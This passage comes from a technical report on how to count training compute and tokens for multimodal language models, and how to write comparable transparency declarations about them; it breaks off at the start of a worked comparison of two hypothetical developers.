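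Wu and colleagues use the same accounting. Their largest model has about 3 billion active parameters and trained on 250 billion text-only tokens and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. The text-only part took 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP and the multimodal part 1.35 × 10²¹. The multimodal ratio (r) is relative to the text-only tokens, so it is 75/250 = 0.3. The multimodal share of the total compute is 75/325, or 23%, so readers who take r for that share will overestimate the multimodal part.

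A separate encoder adds a second term. Shukor and colleagues give the total as

C = 6(N_v D_v + N D)

where N_v is the number of parameters in the encoder, D_v the number of image tokens it processes, and D the number of tokens of all kinds that reach the main model. (Their list of symbols has the descriptions of N_v and D_v the wrong way round, which makes no difference to the product.) The image tokens count twice because both networks process them.

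D_v can also be larger than the number of image tokens in D. An encoder might cut an image into 4,096 patches, process them all and then merge each group of four, so the main model gets only 1,024 tokens. A developer with several encoders needs a term for each. A model that speaks may need another term for a separate speech network, like the one the Qwen team trained on more than 20 million hours of speech.

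#### Frozen parts

Developers often freeze part of a model, running it without changing its parameters. This saves compute, and how much depends on where the frozen part is. The backward pass takes four operations per parameter. Two of them calculate how to change the parameters, which a frozen part never needs. The other two pass the error signal back to earlier parts of the model, which is necessary only if one of those parts is still being trained.

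| Part of the model | Operations per parameter and token |
|---|---|
| Trained | 6 |
| Frozen, with a trained part before it | 4 |
| Frozen, with nothing trained before it | 2 |

*OmniVinci* (2025) froze the image and audio encoders during joint training on about 200 billion tokens. Those encoders come first, so their compute factor is 2. In its first stage, the Qwen team instead froze the language model and trained the parts that feed it. The language model then costs 4N per token, two-thirds of the normal amount, even though its weights don't change.

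*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives a factor of 4 for frozen parameters in general. The correct factor for a frozen encoder at the input is 2.

A frozen encoder also had to be trained at some point. The European Commission includes the training of pre-existing weights in a model's cumulative compute, and Erben and colleagues recommend also counting parts that the developer trained separately. The Qwen team trained its audio encoder on 40 million hours of sound, or 0.9 trillion tokens at 6.25 a second, before the 4.29 trillion tokens in the published split. The language model also started from the finished weights of Qwen3.5, so the split's 0.92 trillion text tokens are only part of the text used to train Qwen3.5-Omni. A split is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer says which stages it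 covers.

A developer can use a codebook to convert all its images to codes once, before training starts. Erben and colleagues exclude data preprocessing, so the compute for this conversion might not count, while the compute for a frozen encoder that does much the same job during training would. The amount is usually small, but developers should count both the same way.

#### Mixture-of-experts models

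Here too, N counts only the active parameters. In Wu and colleagues' models, for example, each image or text token uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer, so the compute still divides in proportion to the tokens. If a developer gave images their own, larger experts, that would no longer hold, and each modality would need its own value of N.

Published values of N need checking before they are used to estimate compute, because they may include inactive parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues define N as the total number of parameters, as their equation for predicting loss requires. One of their models has 12.6 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active, and was trained on 185 billion text tokens and 7.5 billion tokens each of images and audio. Its training compute is 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP when calculated from active parameters, and using the total would overstate it more than threefold, at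 1.5 × 10²² FLOP.

### A full split

The following example is invented, but its token rates are ones that appear above. A developer trains a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

- 1 billion images at 1,024 tokens each, with 200 tokens of captions or surrounding text per image
- 5 million hours of speech at 25 tokens a second, with transcripts of 12,000 tokens an hour
- 5 million hours of silent video at one frame a second and 70 tokens a frame
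- text-only documents for the remaining 12.01 trillion tokens

Images and video frames go through an encoder with 1 billion parameters, which processes four patches for every token it passes on. Audio goes through an encoder with 0.5 billion parameters. The developer trains both encoders along with the main model. Compute is in units of 10²² FLOP:

| Kind of token | Tokens (trillions) | Main model | Encoder | Total | Share of compute |
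|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only documents | 12.01 | 504.3 | – | 504.3 | 79.3% |
| Images | 1.02 | 43.0 | 2.5 | 45.5 | 7.2% |
| Text with images | 0.20 | 8.4 | – | 8.4 | 1.3% |
| Audio | 0.45 | 18.9 | 0.1 | 19.0 | 3.0% |
| Transcripts with audio | 0.06 | 2.5 | – | 2.5 | 0.4% |
| Video frames | 1.26 | 52.9 | 3.0 | 55.9 | 8.8% |
| Total | 15.00 | 630.0 | 5.6 | 635.6 | 100% |

As a check on one row, the images take 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.024 × 10¹²) = 4.30 × 10²³ FLOP in the main model. The encoder processes four times as many patches, which adds 6 × 10⁹ × (4.096 × 10¹²) = 2.5 × 10²² FLOP.

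The encoders add less than 1% to the total, and freezing them would cut their contribution from 5.6 to 1.9 units. A developer of a large model could leave them out and stay well within the Commission's 30% margin, as long as the encoders' earlier training also took little compute. With a main model of 8 billion parameters, the same encoders would add almost 8%.

#### Long sequences

The attention term, 6SdL, can change the split much more because video sequences are long. Suppose the model has the 80 layers and width of 8,192 assumed earlier, and the developer trains on sequences of 131,072 tokens for video and 8,192 for everything else. Attention in the main model then adds 123% to the 6N figure for video tokens and 8% for other tokens.

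The total rises from 6.4 × 10²⁴ to 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and video's share rises from 8.8% to 16%, although video makes up 8% of the tokens. A developer who splits compute in proportion to token count would assign about half of video's compute to the other modalities.

Real training runs use even longer sequences. For the last stage of pretraining Qwen3.5-Omni, the Qwen team raised the maximum sequence length from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens and used more long audio and video. In the 70-billion-parameter example, attention would add 31% to the compute at the first length and 245% at the second. The formula would overstate the compute for Qwen3.5-Omni, because some of its layers replace attention with a substitute that needs less.

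### Captions and surrounding text

Image data usually comes with text, and developers have to decide whether to count that text with the images or with the rest of the text. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) count it with the images. Their follow-up study, *More Than Seeing*, states that its 75 billion multimodal tokens include both the image patches and the associated text. The Qwen team probably does the same. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which covers an earlier model, gives 800 billion tokens of image- and video-"related data", a phrase that seems to include captions.

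The choice can change r greatly. Shukor and colleagues' main mixture was 45% captioned images, 45% documents containing images and 10% text-only data. If those percentages are roughly shares of tokens, r is 90/10 = 9. But they also list an image-to-text ratio of 1.19 for this mixture, so about 46% of the tokens were text, most of it in the multimodal data.

The best rule is to count text that accompanies images as multimodal data, as Wu and colleagues do, and to state how many of the multimodal tokens are text. The multimodal count is used to calculate r, and the number of text tokens within it lets a reader add up all the text and convert it to bytes. In the worked example, r is 2.99/12.01 = 0.25, and including the text in the multimodal data raises the text total from 12.01 to 12.27 trillion tokens.

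The text-only column understates how much text the model learned from, because it leaves out text from illustrated pages. A developer could exploit this by leaving the pictures in its web pages. This could move 2 trillion tokens of text to the multimodal column, where a reader who looked only at text-only data would miss them. The separate count of text within the multimodal data prevents this, but the developer has to record it during tokenization, since it can be hard to reconstruct later.

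### Transcripts

A recording can enter training as sound, a transcript or both. The simplest rule is to classify data by what the model processes instead of where it came from. A transcript by itself is text-only data, while one alongside sound or video frames is text within multimodal data, like a caption. If the model gets both the sound and the transcript, both count.

Under this rule, a million hours of podcasts could count as 12 billion text tokens, 90 billion audio tokens at 25 a second, or 102 billion tokens combined. The audio column then no longer shows how much recorded audio the developer used, so a declaration should also give the number of hours that were transcribed.

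Emu3.5's video transcripts clearly belong in the multimodal column, because BAAI's researchers interleaved them with the frames. The model processed no sound from these videos. Even if people talked throughout all 6.8 million hours, the transcripts would be only about 80 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the 13 trillion, so how transcripts are classified hardly affects the total for video. It matters more for audio. If the 1.99 trillion tokens in the Qwen team's audio row include a full transcript of every recording, they represent about 58 million hours of sound instead of 88 million.

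Producing transcripts can also add compute. The Qwen team used a speech-recognition model to produce the text for its 40 million hours of audio. Machine-made transcripts and captions would probably fall under the Commission's rule on synthetic data.

### Text shown in images

Scanned pages, slides and screenshots are images that contain words. The only practical rule is to count the pixels as image tokens whatever they show, and to count words as text only when the model receives them as text. The way Google counts tokens for PDF files in Gemini is a good example to follow. At the medium setting, a page counts as 560 image tokens, plus the tokens of any text stored in the file.

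This rule has the biggest drawback of the four, because it can leave a lot of text out of the text count. In an invented example, a billion scanned pages of 500 words each would be 0.56 trillion image tokens at Gemini's medium setting. As text, the same pages would be about 0.65 trillion tokens, but none of these would appear in the text column. The words are readable at that setting, since Google advises that more tokens per page rarely improve text recognition for standard documents.

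A developer could therefore declare less text by training on pictures of text instead. Counting the words in every image would prevent this, but the developer would have to run text recognition on all its images, and the count would depend on the software. Estimating and declaring the share of images that are documents or screenshots takes much less work.

### Tokens the model reads but doesn't predict

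Some models, such as Emu3.5, learn to predict image tokens, while others only take them as input. Wu and colleagues calculated the loss on text tokens alone in both studies, so the images served as context for predicting the text around them.

Developers should count every token that the main model processes and state separately how many it had to predict. Leaving out the unpredicted tokens would understate the compute, as it would for the Apertus 1.5 tokens that had no prediction target. An unpredicted image token still takes about 6N FLOPs, because the error from later text flows back through it. In the worked example, a developer who counted only text would declare 12.27 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion and understate the main model's compute by 18%.

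The number of predictions can't safely replace the number of tokens in other cases either. During training, HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni's text backbone predicted several future tokens from each position, so it made more predictions than the number of tokens it processed.

A drawback of the rule is that the total can include tokens that carry no information. Wu and colleagues showed this by training pairs of models on the same examples, one with the images and one with a blank placeholder in place of every image patch. Both models in a pair have the same declared total of 325 billion tokens, the same r and the same compute. Developers may also add blank tokens to ordinary training sequences to make them equal in length. They should count these tokens in the compute figure but not in the amount of data.

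## What non-text training adds to text ability

Text-equivalent compute is the right amount of training compute to count when predicting how well a multimodal model handles text. It is the compute a text-only model of the same design would need to reach the same loss on ordinary text. Two simple ways to estimate it are to count all of the multimodal model's training compute or to count only the compute spent on text-only data.

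Both are special cases of one formula:

text-equivalent compute = 6N × (D_text + w × D_mm)

D_text is the number of tokens in the text-only data, D_mm is the number in the multimodal data, and w is how many text tokens one multimodal token is worth. Counting all tokens equally sets w to 1, and counting only the text-only data sets it to 0. If w is negative, the multimodal data makes the model worse at text.

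For the 70-billion-parameter model with 3 trillion multimodal tokens among its 15 trillion, the two rules give 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The first figure is 25% higher, which equals the multimodal ratio r (3/12). The experiments below suggest that w is well under 1, but their results differ on whether it is positive or negative.

### Adding images to a fixed amount of text

Wu and colleagues trained models of six sizes, with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. Each model got 250 billion tokens of text-only data, plus 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents. The researchers recorded the loss on the text-only data separately, then fitted this equation to the lowest losses at each budget:

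L = E + (K / C_text)^β

C_text is the compute spent on text-only data, and E is the loss that no amount of compute removes. E and β are the same for every mixture, but K varies with the multimodal ratio. Dividing a mixture's K by the K for pure text gives g, the share of the text-only model's compute that the mixed model must spend on text to reach the same loss. The mixed model's total compute is then (1 + r) × g times that of the text-only model.

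| Multimodal ratio (r) | g | Extra total compute to match text-only loss | Text-equivalent share of total compute | Worth of a multimodal token (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 4.7% | 95% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | 9.8% | 91% | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 16.9% | 86% | 0.37 |

The last two columns follow from g. For the largest model at a ratio of 0.3, the calculation is:

1. The text-only data took 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP and the multimodal data 1.35 × 10²¹, for a total of 5.85 × 10²¹.
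2. The text-equivalent compute is 4.5 × 10²¹ / 0.899 = 5.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 86% of the total.
3. The multimodal data therefore added about 0.5 × 10²¹ FLOP of text-equivalent compute. That is 37% of what it cost, so w is 0.37.

By this estimate, counting everything overstates the text-equivalent compute by 17% at a ratio of 0.3, and counting only text understates it by 10%.

The estimate compares the best model for each mixture, and the best size may differ between mixtures, so adding images to a model of fixed size might not give the same result. The estimate is also very sensitive to small errors in the loss. In a later fit at a ratio of 0.3, β was 0.198, so a 1% error in the part of the loss above E changes the compute estimate by about 5%. The whole benefit at that ratio corresponds to only about a 2% reduction in that part of the loss.

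Benchmark scores are too noisy to settle the matter. Wu and colleagues averaged 16 text benchmarks for the 3-billion-parameter models:

| Multimodal ratio | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after 250 billion tokens of all kinds | 44.8 | 44.5 | 44.1 | 44.4 |
| Score after 250 billion text-only tokens | 44.8 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 46.0 |

The mixed models scored slightly lower than the text-only model at equal total compute, and slightly higher when trained on the same amount of text. This fits a value of w between 0 and 1, but the differences are small compared with the random variation. For example, the text-only model's score on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, jumped from 39.8 to 45.0 between its last two checkpoints. Wu and colleagues conclude only that text performance was broadly comparable when the amount of training text was equal.

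### Replacing the images with blanks

The benefit could come from the images or from the text around them. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu and colleagues separated the two by training pairs of models, one with real images and one with blank placeholders, at a ratio of 0.3.

The content of the images made practically no difference to loss on text-only data. Within each pair, the model with blanks ranged from 0.095% better to 0.128% worse, and the average difference was 0.006%. Average scores on 15 general text benchmarks were also close.

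Images helped the models predict the accompanying text. Removing the images raised the loss on that text by about 3% at the smallest compute budget and 8% at the largest. A falling loss on captions or illustrated documents therefore partly reflects how well a model uses images.

If the images add nothing, the benefit most likely comes from the accompanying text. At a ratio of 0.3, w would be 0.37 if 37% of the multimodal tokens were text and each of those text tokens was worth as much as any other. That share is plausible, because about 40% of the multimodal tokens in Shukor and colleagues' main mixture were text, assuming the mixture's percentages are roughly shares of tokens.

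A fixed share of text should give the same w at every ratio, but the estimates fall from 0.50 to 0.37. This could easily be noise, since at a ratio of 0.1, a w of 0.40 would require g to be 0.962 instead of 0.952, a difference of only about 0.2% in the part of the loss above E.

Another possible source is the training schedule. Every update used about 8 million tokens, counting text and non-text together, so a model with a ratio of 0.3 made 30% more updates while training on the same text. The comparison with blanks can't rule this out, because both models in a pair made the same number of updates.

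If the accompanying text is the main source, counting all text tokens, including those in the multimodal data, works better than either simple rule. In the full split from the previous section, 12.01 trillion tokens were text-only documents and another 0.26 trillion were captions, surrounding text and transcripts. Counting all text gives 5.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2% more than counting text-only documents. Applying Wu and colleagues' results directly would give about 5.6 × 10²⁴, which is probably too high, because less than a tenth of that developer's multimodal tokens are text.

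### A scaling law in which images harm text

Khandelwal and colleagues reached a less favorable result. They trained 268 mixture-of-experts models on text, images and audio, with 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters and up to 150 billion tokens. They then fitted a law in which other modalities can change both the effective size of the model and the effective amount of text:

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

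N_eff = N × exp(c × (1 − h))

D_eff = D_text × exp(v × h_vision + u × h_audio)

Here h is text's share of all training tokens, and h_vision and h_audio are the shares of the other two modalities. The coefficient c describes competition for the model's parameters, while v and u describe how vision and audio data change the value of the text data. The full law also discounts repeated data. For text, the fit gives:

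| Coefficient | Value | Effect on text if negative |
|---|---|---|
| c (capacity) | −0.46 | Fewer effective parameters |
| v (vision to text) | −0.558 | Less effective text data |
| u (audio to text) | +0.146, but unstable | Less effective text data |

Khandelwal and colleagues illustrate the law with a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion vision tokens. Vision's share is 100/1,100, or 9.1%, so the effective amount of text is 1 trillion × exp(−0.558 × 0.091) = 950 billion tokens. The vision data has cancelled about 50 billion text tokens. (They give 50.7 billion, from a linear approximation. The exponential gives 49.5 billion.)

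This example leaves out the capacity term, which adds nearly as much again. The effective number of parameters is N × exp(−0.46 × 0.091), or 96% of N. A text-only model with the same loss would have 4% fewer parameters and train on 5% less text, so it would use 0.96 × 0.95 = 91% of the compute the mixed model used on text, or 83% of the mixed model's total compute. In terms of w, each vision token cancelled the benefit of about 0.9 text tokens.

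#### Audio

The audio coefficient is positive in the main fit, but its sign isn't reliable. When the researchers refitted the law to random 90% subsets of the runs, the coefficient averaged +0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.29. They therefore treat audio as having a negligible effect on learning from text.

That conclusion covers only the data term. The capacity term depends on all non-text tokens, including audio. Even with u set to zero, the law implies that audio reduces text-equivalent compute by 4% at a ratio of 0.1 and by 10% at 0.3. This may overstate audio's effect, because audio and vision share a single capacity coefficient and vision may account for most of its value.

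There is other evidence that training on audio needn't damage text ability. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) describes SpeLangy, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that started as a text model and was then trained on speech and text. Its text scores rose well above those of the original model, though the additional text may have caused the improvement rather than the audio.

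#### How reliable the coefficients are

The combined penalty from images is better established than its division into two parts. In a mixture of only text and images, c and v multiply the same number, the share of tokens that aren't text, so one can grow while the other shrinks. Refits to smaller sets of models show this:

| Models used in the fit | v | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two smallest sizes | −0.04 | −0.66 | −0.70 |
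| Three smallest | −0.57 | −0.54 | −1.11 |
| Four smallest | −0.58 | −0.42 | −1.00 |
| Five smallest | −0.28 | −0.71 | −0.98 |
| All six | −0.56 | −0.46 | −1.02 |

The sum stays near −1 once the fit includes at least three sizes. A version of the law with no transfer between modalities fits the runs about as well on average, though its largest error is bigger. The value of −0.558 shouldn't be quoted on its own as the effect of images on text.

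The law's prediction errors for larger models are much bigger than the effect of interference from images and audio. The researchers tested the law on the 12.6-billion-parameter model from the previous section, which trained mostly on text. The predicted text loss was 2.487 and the actual loss was 2.426, an error of 2.5%. Since E is 1.91, the part of the loss that more training could remove was 11% lower than predicted. According to the law, improving the loss that much would take almost twice the compute, while interference accounts for about 5% of text-equivalent compute in this run. Even if the error comes from the law's size and data terms, a developer couldn't use the law to measure a 5% effect in a much larger model.

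### Why the two studies disagree

The two sets of estimates differ even at a ratio of 0.1. This table shows how much more total compute a mixed model needs to match a text-only model. The last column assumes that all the non-text data is vision data:

| Multimodal ratio | If every token counts equally | Wu and colleagues | If only text counts | Khandelwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 5% | 10% | 21% |
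| 0.2 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 17% | 30% | 64% |

At a ratio of 0.3, the text-equivalent share of total compute is 86% by one estimate and 61% by the other. When the number of text tokens is held equal, adding multimodal data improves text ability in Wu and colleagues' study, but adding vision data reduces it in Khandelwal and colleagues' study. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

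Wu and colleagues fed images to their models as continuous patches and trained the models to predict only text. Khandelwal and colleagues converted images to discrete codes and trained their models to predict those codes as well as text. Half of their vision data put the caption before the image, which teaches a model to generate pictures. This uses some of the model's capacity for a task that helps little with text.

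Khandelwal and colleagues found a related pattern in how text affects vision. Their joint fit gives a coefficient of −0.583, but when they fitted image understanding and image generation separately, text helped understanding (+0.400) and harmed generation (−0.716). They don't report the same split for the effect of images on text, so image generation is a plausible but unproven cause of the harm to text.

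**Text in the multimodal data.** Wu and colleagues' multimodal data included illustrated documents, which can contain long passages of ordinary prose. Khandelwal and colleagues used captioned images. They also split each image into four times as many codes as Wu and colleagues' larger patches would give, so the caption is a smaller share of the total tokens.

**Shared parameters.** Khandelwal and colleagues checked which experts their models used for each modality. The largest model sent text and images to almost exactly the same experts in the same proportions, so the two modalities competed for the same parameters. Models that keep some parameters separate may be less affected by this competition.

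Wu and colleagues kept the text fixed and added multimodal data, while Khandelwal and colleagues kept the total at 100 billion tokens in most of their runs with text and images, so more vision data meant less text. Khandelwal and colleagues had no text-only runs between 40 and 100 billion tokens, so they relied on their fitted curve to separate the harm done by images from the effect of having less text. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) raises a similar objection to several earlier studies: adding text-only data to captioned images changes both the amount of data and the share that is paired, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

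#### Video without captions

A third set of experiments helps narrow down the causes. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models with 1.5 billion active parameters on 520 billion text tokens and 520 billion multimodal tokens. They compared each model with one trained on the same text tokens alone.

Adding video without text left perplexity on web text about the same, or slightly better. Adding captioned images made it slightly worse. On a separate collection of notes, which differed more from the training text, all the mixtures did somewhat worse than the text-only model.

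These models also learned to generate images, so image generation doesn't always harm text. But they generated images from continuous vectors instead of codes, and had separate feed-forward layers for text and images. Feed-forward layers hold most of a transformer's parameters. In a related experiment with the same data and compute, switching from shared to separate layers lowered text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13. Under Khandelwal and colleagues' law, a ratio of 1 would make text-equivalent compute 40% lower than the compute spent on text. The results for video are much closer to a w of zero.

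Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions worsened text perplexity because they are written differently from ordinary text. Perplexity worsened more with captions that measured as less similar in meaning to the web text, and machine-written captions were the least similar. This is a reason not to count captions in full toward a total for all text. Prose from illustrated documents probably deserves more credit than captions.

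The studies differ in too many ways to show how much each factor matters. The most useful details for judging a declared token count are whether the model learned to predict images, how much text the multimodal data contained, and whether that text was captions or prose.

### Why average loss can't stand in for text loss

Some multimodal scaling laws predict an average loss over several kinds of data. Shukor and colleagues show why this figure is a poor guide to text ability. They trained 457 models, and for their main mixture they fitted separate laws to the loss on each kind of data:

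| Test data | Loss that remains with unlimited training | Fall in loss when compute doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2.22 | 2.9% |
| Illustrated documents | 1.97 | 3.1% |
| Captioned images | 1.57 | 4.1% |
| Average | 1.90 | 3.3% |

The average loss falls faster than the text loss, largely because caption loss falls quickly. A reader who used the average to track text ability would overestimate the progress.

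Text also took longer to learn than captions. Shukor and colleagues compared models trained from scratch with models that started from a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The models trained from scratch caught up on captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but might need up to 1 trillion to catch up on text and illustrated documents. These results don't give a value for w, because estimating it would require text-only models trained on the same text. The laws predicted the loss of a model with 8 billion parameters well, but Shukor and colleagues leave open whether the laws hold for extremely large models.

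The idea that modalities first compete and then help each other comes from an older law, which also uses an average. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images and code. For a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds, their law is

L = (L₁ + L₂) / 2 − S + A / N^α + B / (D₁ + D₂)^β

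L₁ and L₂ are the losses of two separate models, each trained on one kind of data. S is the largest reduction in loss that training on both kinds together can give. The last two terms are the loss added by competition between them, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. When this added loss falls below S, the joint model does better than the two separate ones. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the crossing point the competition barrier.

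For speech and text, they predicted that a 28-billion-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens would reach the barrier with the least compute. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier.

A model above 28 billion parameters doesn't necessarily gain text ability from audio. The barrier applies to the average of speech and text, so text could get worse while speech improves by more. The test model also had fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, compared with more than 200 for the 70-billion-parameter example.

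Khandelwal and colleagues left S out of their own law, arguing that with unlimited text and an unlimited model, other modalities shouldn't change the lowest possible loss on text. Wu and colleagues likewise used one value of E for every mixture. If images do lower the lowest possible loss on text, no fixed w could describe the benefit, because a text-only model could never reach the same loss.

### Abilities that text loss misses

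Two models with the same text loss can still differ on particular tasks, most clearly on spatial reasoning from written descriptions. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu and colleagues tested their paired models on 15 text-only benchmarks, with questions such as where an object is after a series of moves. At 3 billion active parameters, the model trained with real images scored 44.3% and the one trained with blank ones scored 39.9%.

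The two models were trained on the same text, so the difference between their scores must come from the images or from random variation between runs. Real images gave the higher score at five of the six model sizes, but the gap didn't grow steadily with size. It was 3.6 points at 128 million parameters and only about 1.2 at 590 and 874 million.

The gains were most consistent in locating objects, following routes and planning. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, the largest model solved 27.6% of problems after training with images and 21.0% after training with blanks. On tasks about geometry and physical common sense, the average gain during training was close to zero.

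A gain in spatial reasoning would barely change the average score on general text benchmarks, because spatial reasoning is a small part of most of them. A gain of 4 points on one benchmark out of 16 raises the average by only 0.25 points. Readers interested in robotics or route planning therefore need scores on those tasks, because no single compute figure can represent both general text ability and spatial reasoning.

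### When a text-only count is good enough

Counting everything is the worse of the two simple rules, since none of these experiments suggests that a multimodal token is worth as much as a text token. Counting only text gives a figure near the middle of the estimates. The next table shows how far the text-equivalent compute could be from that figure, with Wu and colleagues' results as the favorable case and Khandelwal and colleagues' as the unfavorable one:

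| Multimodal ratio | Favorable case | Unfavorable case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% higher | 9% lower |
| 0.2 | 9% higher | 16% lower |
| 0.3 | 11% higher | 21% lower |
| 1 | not tested | 40% lower |

Up to a ratio of about 0.1, a text-only count is good enough for almost any comparison, because the possible error is under 10%, less than a change of tokenizer can cause. Up to 0.3, the count still supports a rough ranking, since the error stays within the 30% that the European Commission allows for compute estimates. Two developers whose text-only figures differ by less than about 20% shouldn't be ranked on those figures.

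These limits come from small models. The largest runs in both studies used around 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute of the 70-billion-parameter example. Aghajanyan and colleagues' law implies that competition for parameters might matter less in a bigger model, but nobody measured w at that scale in these experiments.

A text-only count can also be misleading at a low ratio if much of the text is in illustrated web pages. In that case, it is better to count all the text and treat captions as the least certain part.

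The order of training also matters, and a total token count doesn't show it. Khandelwal and colleagues took a model that had trained on 100 billion text tokens and continued its training in two ways. With 40 billion more text tokens and 5 billion each of images and audio, the text loss ended at 2.59, within about 1% of their law's prediction. With only 10 billion more text tokens and 20 billion each of images and audio, it ended at 2.78, almost 7% above the prediction. By the law's exponents, that gap is the same as losing about three-quarters of the text-equivalent compute. The researchers think the text loss would have recovered with longer training.

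Many developers build multimodal models by adding images and sound to a finished text model. In the published split for Qwen3.5-Omni, the non-text portion is 3.7 times the text portion, far outside the range in which anyone has estimated w for a model trained from scratch. For a model like Qwen3.5-Omni, a reader needs the text loss or text benchmark scores from before and after the multimodal stage.

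## Writing a comparable declaration

A useful declaration lets readers calculate how much compute the training took, how much text the model processed, and how much of the compute went to non-text data. Developers rarely publish all the numbers needed for this, although existing proposals call for most of them.

### What existing proposals ask for

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scoring scheme from Stanford University, comes closest to a general standard. Its 2025 edition gives developers credit for data size if they report it by modality, in units such as tokens, images or bytes. For languages, developers need to report the share of documents in each language that makes up at least 1% of the data. For compute, they need to report the number of operations and explain how they measured it.

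*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the index's criteria to 41 open-weight releases. Of these, 37 met the criterion for data size, but only two met the criterion for languages and only two met the criterion for compute. Llama 3.1, for example, got no credit for compute because Meta stated a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP without explaining how it arrived at the figure. So these developers usually publish an amount of data, but not the details that would make it comparable.

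Even full marks on the index wouldn't guarantee a fair comparison, because it accepts token counts without any information about the tokenizer and figures with only one significant digit. Rounding to one digit would turn 2.4 and 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP into 2 and 3 × 10²⁵, making a 30% lead look like 50%. Two digits are a better minimum. Of the proposals covered here, only the 2024 blueprint by Warso and colleagues would have let readers calculate bytes per token.

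The most detailed industry rules for counting compute are in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*. The Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and leaving out discarded versions of the model and calculations repeated only to save memory. It also allows approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, a much stricter limit than the European Commission's 30% margin. Under the 5% rule, the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example could ignore its encoders, which add less than 1%, but not attention, which adds 8% even on sequences of 8,192 tokens.

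Developers can calculate compute either from parameters and tokens or from their hardware, and the results often differ. Erben and colleagues report a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates in which the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4. They recommend using the harmonic mean, which for estimates of 2.4 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 2.8 × 10²⁵. A declaration should also give both estimates, because the gap between them shows how uncertain the total is. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) proposes a standard table that lists the type and number of chips, the training time and the share of the chips' capacity in use, which is nearly everything the hardware method requires.

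### The fields

Combining these proposals with the conversions from earlier sections gives the following list:

| Field | Unit | What readers can calculate | Possible error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | number | Compute, and bytes per parameter | Over threefold, if they use a mixture-of-experts model's total |
| Text tokens, processed and distinct | tokens | Text compute, and how often text repeats | 164-fold in the Commission's most extreme example |
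| Bytes per token on the reference corpus, for each kind of text | bytes | A comparison of tokenizers on the same text | About 13%, if developers choose their own English corpora |
| Bytes per token on the training mixture | bytes | Total text in bytes | 25% between tokenizers that average 4 and 5 |
| Text in each major language group, and code | bytes | Parity-adjusted text, or text in one language | About fivefold for Burmese |
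| Image, audio and video tokens, separately | tokens | The multimodal ratio (r) | 30% too much text compute at a ratio of 0.3 |
| Raw quantity and conversion setting for each of these | images or hours; tokens per image, frame or second | The amount of non-text data | 16-fold between 256 and 4,096 tokens per image |
| Encoder size, tokens, and whether frozen | parameters, tokens | Encoder compute | Under 1% for a large model, 8% for a small one |
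| Compute by modality | FLOP | The share spent on text | Half of video's compute, if its sequences are long |
| Total compute, with the method | FLOP | A comparison of training effort | A factor of about 1.4 between methods |
| Classification rules for captions, transcripts, pictures of text and unpredicted tokens | short statement | Whether two developers' ratios mean the same thing | 0.65 trillion words' worth of tokens in a billion scanned pages |
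| Uncertainty | percent | Which differences are real | A factor of almost 1.9 between equal totals, at a 30% margin |

Images, audio and video need separate lines partly because no single standard applies to their token counts. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, a tenfold increase in compute raises the best number of text tokens about 3.2-fold but the best number of audio tokens only 2.4-fold.

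Developers should complete the list for each model, since models in one family can differ in data as well as size. The Swiss National AI Institute's public summary gives one set of figures for both sizes of Apertus 1.5. But *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical paper, reports that the 70-billion-parameter version stopped training before it had processed the full multimodal mixture, because its developers moved the machines to their next project. Each stage of training also needs a separate entry, since the prediction task can change between stages. The Apertus models learned to predict image and audio tokens as well as text in the first stage, but only text from the second stage on.

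A new model's declaration should state which figures carry over from the previous model's. When Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases, the later release met fewer criteria in 11 cases and more in only six. For instance, Llama 2 earned credit for reporting language shares, but Llama 3.1 did not. If the tokenizer hasn't changed, one sentence saying so saves measuring it again.

### Comparing two rivals

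Two hypothetical developers, Rival A and Rival B, each train a dense model with 200 billion parameters. All their text is English, and none of B's text accompanies its images.

| | Rival A | Rival B |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | 20 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Bytes per text token | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Image tokens | none | 6 trillion |
| All tokens | 20 trillion | 26 trillion |

The comparison takes five steps:

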